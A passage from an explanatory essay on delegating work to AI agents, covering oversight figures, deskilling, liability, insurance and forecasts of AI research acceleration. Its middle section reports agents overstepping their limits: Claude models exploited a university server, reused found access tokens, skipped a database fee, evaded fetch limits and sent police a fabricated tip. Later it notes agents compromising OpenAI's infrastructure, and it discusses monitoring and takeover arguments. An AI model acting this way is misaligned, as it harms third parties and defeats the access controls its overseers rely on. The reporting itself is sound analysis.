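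Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on very simple ones (87%), perhaps because complex tasks can have too many steps for a person to approve each one. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, looked irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. People were therefore mostly delegating where the harm was low. Companies may also have had staff review the results later, which Anthropic couldn't see.

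AI companies delegate far more than this to their own agents. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model graded each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

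杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where people give high-level instructions and supervise while the AI does most of the work. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic's own model did the grading and is not an ideal judge of the company's progress, but the rise would be steep even if the grading contained large errors.

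Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google counted code changes and Anthropic counted research tasks, so although Google's figures look more modest, they don't show that it delegates less than Anthropic. Work that Claude "leads" under high-level instructions might well count towards Google's 88%.

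Supervising this much work also takes machines. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. 凤凰网 adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. Human supervisors at Anthropic therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and depend on the software to choose the right ones.

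### Access is not permission

On 18 July 2026 a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

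Anthropic didn't notice the false tip until 28 September, and told the police in October. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and said that no investigator had received it. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department also pointed out that such cases involve grieving families, and told technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to the police.

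A human temp with the same instructions would almost certainly have left the form alone, because people bring to a job a great deal of unstated knowledge about what is out of bounds. Anthropic had written a list of forbidden actions, and such a list can't cover every bad idea. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and clicking links, would have prevented the tip even if no one had foreseen it, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing anything useful that no one had thought to list.

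The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of the others, the agent ran into an obstacle and found a way round it:

- Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, discovered a flaw there and ran commands on the server.
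- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens, which act like passwords, in the settings file of a local government's property map. It used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
- During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee.
- Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it had for fetching web pages.

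Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Much of an agent's usefulness also comes from persistence. A programmer wants an agent to try another approach when a software library won't install, and training on finished tasks rewards it for doing so. The agent then has to distinguish a fault its owner wants it to get past from a barrier somebody else put there on purpose. The agent can get into the database with a token from a public file, but the agency hasn't given it permission to do so.

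Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The company briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built software that, in tests, blocked all the described actions. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also acknowledged that training models to behave well isn't enough by itself, at least for now. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for outside verification. Anthropic gave no rate, so the report can't show how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use.

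The incidents also show a weakness in the cost test, which counts only harm that the person delegating cares about. Most of the possible harm here was to a police department, a university and several public agencies. An owner who ignores harm to others will delegate too readily and check too little.

### Supervisors who get out of practice

The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge who can step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often works badly. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the controls and take over if something went wrong.

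Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill when they no longer run the plant by hand. They also know less about the plant's current state than someone who has spent the last hour running it. An emergency is likely to involve unusual conditions, so operators need more than ordinary skill when they are most out of practice. Bainbridge observed that the first generation of supervisors could rely on what they had learned as manual operators, but their successors would not have that experience.

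Watching the machine is hard too. Research on attention had shown that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. A company can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell when one is wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

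Coding agents can produce a milder version of this within an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, software makes many of these decisions. Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click every few steps, but says that in one set of cases it would have failed to prevent 11% of the actions. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

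If the reviewer in the earlier example is tired and catches half of the failures instead of 90%, the success rate needed to pass the cost test rises from 55% to 79%. The reviewer may not realise this, since a missed failure looks the same as a success until it does harm.

Medicine offers some evidence that skill itself can decline. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months, so the software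 may not account for the whole drop.

A randomised experiment supports the same conclusion for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, which a supervisor of coding agents needs to be good at. However, the experiment measured what people learned in one sitting, and a programmer who works with agents for a year may pick up other useful skills.

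Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. But the experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often were still paying attention. Their agent went wrong several times an hour, whereas Bainbridge's operators watched a process in which almost nothing happened. If agents become reliable enough to need help only once a week, programmers will be in much the same position as those operators.

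Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. A software team could similarly have each member do some tasks without an agent, or could plant known errors in agents' work to see how many its reviewers catch. Planting errors would also let the team measure *d* instead of guessing it. Both practices would use up some of the time that delegation saves, and a manager under pressure to produce more would be tempted to drop them.

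### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not correctly identified her or predicted her path. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for roles like hers, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails.

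Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let companies shift the blame to the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that someone else was at fault.

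An agent can also commit its owner to a deal. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. If the trip agent agrees to a coach firm's cancellation fee and the school later cancels, the school will probably owe the fee.

It is much less clear how owners and developers should share the cost. The secretary chose the agent and gave it a card, one company built the model, and another may have built the scaffold. If the agent books the wrong date, the cause could be her instructions, the model's mistake or a summary that left out a sentence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes some claims against developers easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured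 by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses such as a wasted deposit. The European Commission also proposed a directive on other claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Companies usually insure themselves against mistakes by their staff, but some insurers have become reluctant to cover mistakes by AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover.

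Agents' mistakes are hard to insure partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a serious mistake by its agent. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its price accordingly. If they come from a fault in a model that all the businesses use, the insurer may have no claims for years and then 10,000 at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake.

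Specialists have started to sell the cover that general insurers may exclude. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that pays if an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, has them audited against a published standard before covering them. An accurate premium would give an owner a rough figure for the cost of an agent's uncaught failures, which is the hardest part of the delegation test to estimate. Insurers normally estimate such costs from years of claims, but agents haven't been acting alone for long enough to produce many. Incident reports could fill part of the gap. The White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), but that wouldn't cover mistakes such as a wrong date on a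 school trip.

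## Is the lag a matter of time, or is something missing?

If insurers wait five years to collect enough claims, the agents they cover may have changed a lot. How much depends on why agents lag behind people now, and researchers disagree about that.

Some think the lag is only a matter of time, because the tasks agents can manage get longer every few months. Others think agents lack an ability, such as learning on the job, that they won't gain from more of the same progress. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that organisations, rules and safety needs determine how fast AI comes into use, however capable the models become.

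### A stage in a steady trend

If the lag is only a stage in a trend, a month-long task differs from a day-long one only in degree. METR's time horizon is the length of task that agents complete half the time, and Kinniment and colleagues extrapolate it to 200 hours in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes about 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. Another year at the same rate would bring the horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

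Cautious forecasts have been too low so far. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week falls between the two, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

Cotra also suggests that the longest tasks may not need a proportionally longer horizon. A team can split a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks, though it can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the pieces. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

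The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has repeatedly brought its forecasts forward. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The date moved partly because Kokotajlo now thought such a system needed an 80% horizon of one year, not three. If the horizon doubles every four months, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

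Their November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is much bolder. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

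| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, fitted to METR's estimate of AI's current effect | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. The full model also has a poor recent record. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now thinks had happened by November. The group hasn't worked out why. That error made the forecast too slow, but the next one could make it too fast.

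The best evidence against a steady trend comes from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied 80% horizons more than 110 times as long as those the companies' agents achieved on real assignments. A gap alone doesn't refute the trend, because if horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than METR's but double just as quickly, real work is only five doublings, or about a year and a half, behind. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem for the trend. Naam thinks the gap is widening, but his evidence covers only June to October and uses the 80% horizon, which impossible assignments can hold down.

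### Missing abilities

In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel compared prompting a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next, who has never played either. No set of instructions would produce a good saxophonist this way. Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, study their failures and pick up small improvements. He guessed that by about 2032, AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

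Some researchers would add that models need far too many examples to learn. A 13-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Developers can gather that much ordinary text, but there aren't a million examples of how to run a particular family firm.

If this is right, agents will keep getting better at whatever a capable newcomer could do but will still trail a colleague who has spent five years on the same project. Claude Code's users often interrupt it to supply context it lacks. But the 16 agents that wrote a C compiler managed with progress notes and tests, and the best models now run a simulated shop for a year without their performance deteriorating. Notes can evidently replace some kinds of learning, but it remains uncertain how much of an experienced employee's judgement anyone can write down.

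Autonomous systems might also lack the ability to choose what to do. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张 recounts a conversation between Patel and three AI researchers. One of them, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, said that a system improving itself would have to keep proposing goals, pursuing them and judging the results for a long time without going off course. He suspected that this autonomy, which comes naturally to people, might be especially hard to reproduce. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, a company that trains models, worried that further progress might need a fundamentally new design that today's systems couldn't help to invent.

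The third researcher, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought models still lacked good judgement in research and engineering, but he expected AI to outperform top experts at all computer-based work in three or four years.

Patel's own views illustrate this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He had watched AI advance in subjects where answers are easy to check, and concluded that it would advance in the same way in AI research.

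Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said that current models' weak learning abilities limit their productivity, and called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He seems to expect automated researchers to find whatever is missing through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. That would work only if research on learning can proceed without the missing ability, and O'Neill worries that it can't.

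### An unpredictable future

In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Barak and Edelman asked whether an AI could take over the world by planning far ahead. Their argument also applies to the question of why agents lag. Over long periods, they wrote, chance and complexity outweigh careful calculation, so extra information-processing power brings diminishing returns. Machines would then have their largest advantage on short, well-defined tasks, and people who used such machines as tools could compete with a machine that made long-term plans itself.

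Weather gives a simple model of diminishing returns. Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ that doubles every τ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. It stays useful for

*T* = τ × log₂(Δ/δ)

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the tolerable level, the forecast is useful for ten days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20. A business may be harder to predict than the weather, because competitors react to its plans.

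Barak and Edelman also pointed to Swedish data in which the heads of large companies scored only moderately above average on cognitive ability tests. If brilliance greatly improved long-range decisions, companies would presumably choose more brilliant leaders.

Commenters disputed both points. One replied that chaos of this sort makes distant states unpredictable in systems that stay within fixed bounds, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time. A planner who can't predict 2030 could still prepare for many versions of it by building up money and better technology. On company heads, a commenter cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, another study of the same Swedish data, which found that chief executives with higher scores ran larger firms and earned more, though the effect wasn't very large. Others noted that some chief executives consistently get better results, and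 that a general test may miss the skills that distinguish them, such as business sense or charisma.

Unpredictability also explains the lag poorly, because it affects people too. It could explain why a machine would manage a shop only slightly better than a good human manager, but not why it would do worse. In Vending-Bench 2, the best model finished with only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could make, so better decisions could earn much more before unpredictability became the limit. A real shop is less predictable than a simulated one, so the limit may be lower there, but today's agents don't seem to have reached it.

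### Organisations, rules and safety

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. New methods can arrive every few months, but people and institutions change much more slowly. Their main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from it, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers, not just replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

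On this account, agents should spread fastest where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs permission to use them. Much of the evidence fits. Programmers delegated a lot of work to agents early on. By contrast, American insurance rules still require a physician to do the final reading of a scan, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

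But AI companies have about as few of these obstacles as any employer, and they want the technology to work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of assignments that would take a person two to four hours. Andon Labs let its agents run 15 businesses without cautious managers holding them back, and the businesses still lost money overall. Institutional obstacles may delay the use of a capable agent, but they don't explain these failures.

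Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with the AI Futures Project. In a joint statement in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They still disagreed about how soon that would happen. A year later, when METR found that models did poorly at designing evaluations, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by their weakness on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He added that understanding it fully would take much more research.

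Safety has also started to affect how quickly companies develop models. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59% within a week. Researchers used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restrictions on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall.

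A wider slowdown is possible. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model at the end of November and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for a slower pace but gave no specifics.

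### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research matters to all four explanations. If AI is already making this research much faster, the trend could steepen and researchers could find missing abilities sooner. Research also takes months and depends on judgement, so a large speed-up would show that AI can contribute to long-range work even if it can't yet do it alone.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses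 gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

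Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions cover the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure. One reason to trust it is that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

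A doubling of progress would imply an even larger effect on researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, explains why:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
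2. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model with equal weights, the pace is proportional to √(*L* × *C*), where *L* is labour and *C* is computing power. If only labour speeds up, it must do so by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times.

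Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, which used much weaker tools than today's, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In a survey for a May report by METR (2026), respondents put their median speed-up at three times and the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to two times. METR suspected that even these figures were too high.

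Anthropic's progress may have accelerated because the company benefited later than OpenAI from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's new pace should hold roughly steady, whereas it should rise again if AI is increasingly responsible.

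Google DeepMind described its own work differently in October. Decrypt reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up and that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models, or using a looser definition of recursive self-improvement. A measured index is better evidence than a general remark, but the October index doesn't cover November.

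Public discoveries have also accelerated unevenly. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, looked for changes in the rate of discovery across several fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated, even before OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts. But the chess program Stockfish was still improving at its usual rate, and so were several other algorithms whose performance is easy to measure.

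The note describes this as puzzling, since a program can check a faster algorithm almost at once. Easy checking alone must not be enough. The note suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that language models may be better suited to some problems than others, or that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. The last possibility would make the public record a poor guide to progress inside Anthropic.

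Even if METR is right, AI research won't necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling driven by labour is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already prevents any large gain. But the shortage could still limit progress later, as researchers think of more ideas than they can test.

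### Observations that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true together. Horizons on METR's tasks could keep doubling while agents fail to learn a particular company's business, and a hospital could take years to adopt an agent that had learned its work. Someone who accepts METR's findings about Anthropic can still expect a long wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

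The explanations do differ in what they predict for the next year or two.

| Observation | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Horizons on real assignments double as fast as METR's | A steady trend |
| Agents match new contractors but not long-serving staff, even with good notes | A missing ability |
| Agents run a shop as well as a good manager, and better models add little | An unpredictable future |
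| Agents run small online firms well, but hospitals and large companies rarely use them | Organisations and rules |

An employer could test fairly cheaply whether agents lack the ability to learn on the job, by giving an agent and a new employee the same job for three months, with the same documents and feedback, and comparing each one's work in the first month with its work in the third. If both improved equally, an inability to learn on the job would be a poor explanation for the lag. If only the employee improved, a longer time horizon on self-contained tasks probably wouldn't eliminate the lag.

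The steady-trend explanation may become harder to test. If Anthropic and other companies delay training their next models for safety reasons, horizons could grow more slowly in 2027 even if the old trend would otherwise have continued. Evaluators would then have to compare models by computing power and research as well as release date, but companies publish little about the first two.
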